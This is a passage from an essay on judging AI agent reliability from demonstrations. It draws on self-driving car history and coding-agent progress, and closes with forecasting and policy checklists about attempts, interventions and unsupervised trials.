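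Supervised miles are weaker evidence than miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that human supervisors may unconsciously smooth over unfamiliar situations. It also calls trying to reach full autonomy by improving a driver-assistance system a "false summit". Waymo has a commercial interest in criticizing that approach, which is roughly Tesla's, but its point about supervision is sound. If a bookkeeper quietly corrects the agent during a trial, the startup may never learn which errors the agent would have made alone. Tesla said in early December 2026 that its robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* notes that it wasn't clear whether that included supervised miles.

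### When skepticism fails

The same history shows why a forecaster shouldn't simply add ten years to every demo. By February 2023, after 14 years of work, Waymo had driven only a million miles without a driver (Waymo, 2023). The total then doubled about every five months and was 271 times as large by June 2026, so a forecast that robotaxis would remain a curiosity for another decade would have been reasonable in early 2023 but wrong. The growing number of ordinary rides was a better signal than any video, because passengers rather than Waymo's engineers chose where the cars went.

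Karpathy made a similar mistake about coding agents. In the October 2025 interview, he said they still felt like elementary-school students. Three months later, according to The Decoder, he had concluded that they crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December. In a February post quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

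This doesn't refute the march of nines, since an agent can "basically work" for a programmer who checks its code and still fail far too often to work unsupervised. Karpathy had also said that the gap between demo and product is largest where failures have serious consequences. But someone who used his earlier skepticism to predict slow adoption of coding agents would have been wrong within months.

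Agents could become reliable faster than self-driving cars did. Patel suggested two reasons in the interview: general AI models already have much of the common sense that self-driving teams had to build, and running another copy of an agent costs far less than building another car. Karpathy agreed with the second reason but doubted that the first was fully true. He also thought software engineering was harder in one respect, because it covers far more kinds of work than driving. Patel estimated that human drivers make about one mistake every seven years. A coding agent would do the equivalent of seven years' work in much less time, so even a very low error rate could mean frequent accidents.

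The bookkeeping agent's mistakes do less harm than car crashes, and someone can usually correct them, so ten years is probably too long a delay. A forecaster should shorten the estimate if the startup's next version succeeds with businesses where this one failed, or if outsiders soon get similar results with their own accounts. Another polished video of the bakery should not change the estimate.

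### Checklists

For forecasters:

1. Write down whether the forecast concerns a first success, an average rate or a long run without failure.
2. Choose a starting estimate from similar agents and similar work before watching the video.
3. Use 1 − (1 − p)^n as the likelihood, and average over several values of n if the company doesn't give one.
4. Ask who chose the task, and apply the new estimate only to comparable tasks.
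5. Adjust for length, messiness and human help, or replace these guesses with a measured rate.
6. Work out the success rate that users need from the cost of an error and the cost of a check.
7. Extend the trend in failures, not a straight line in successes, and try more than one speed.
8. Decide in advance what result would make the forecast earlier or later.

For officials:

1. Before relying on a demonstration, ask for the number of attempts, the tasks tried, the interventions and the cost.
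2. Have someone independent choose at least some of the tasks.
3. Treat one genuine success at something dangerous as an early warning, even if the agent usually fails. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about their app four weeks before they published, because agents may soon be able to flood app stores with spam.
4. Before an agent works without supervision, ask for results from trials in which nobody corrected it, and match the evidence required to the harm an error could do.
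5. Review the decision at least once a year, since an agent's failure rate can change a great deal in that time.
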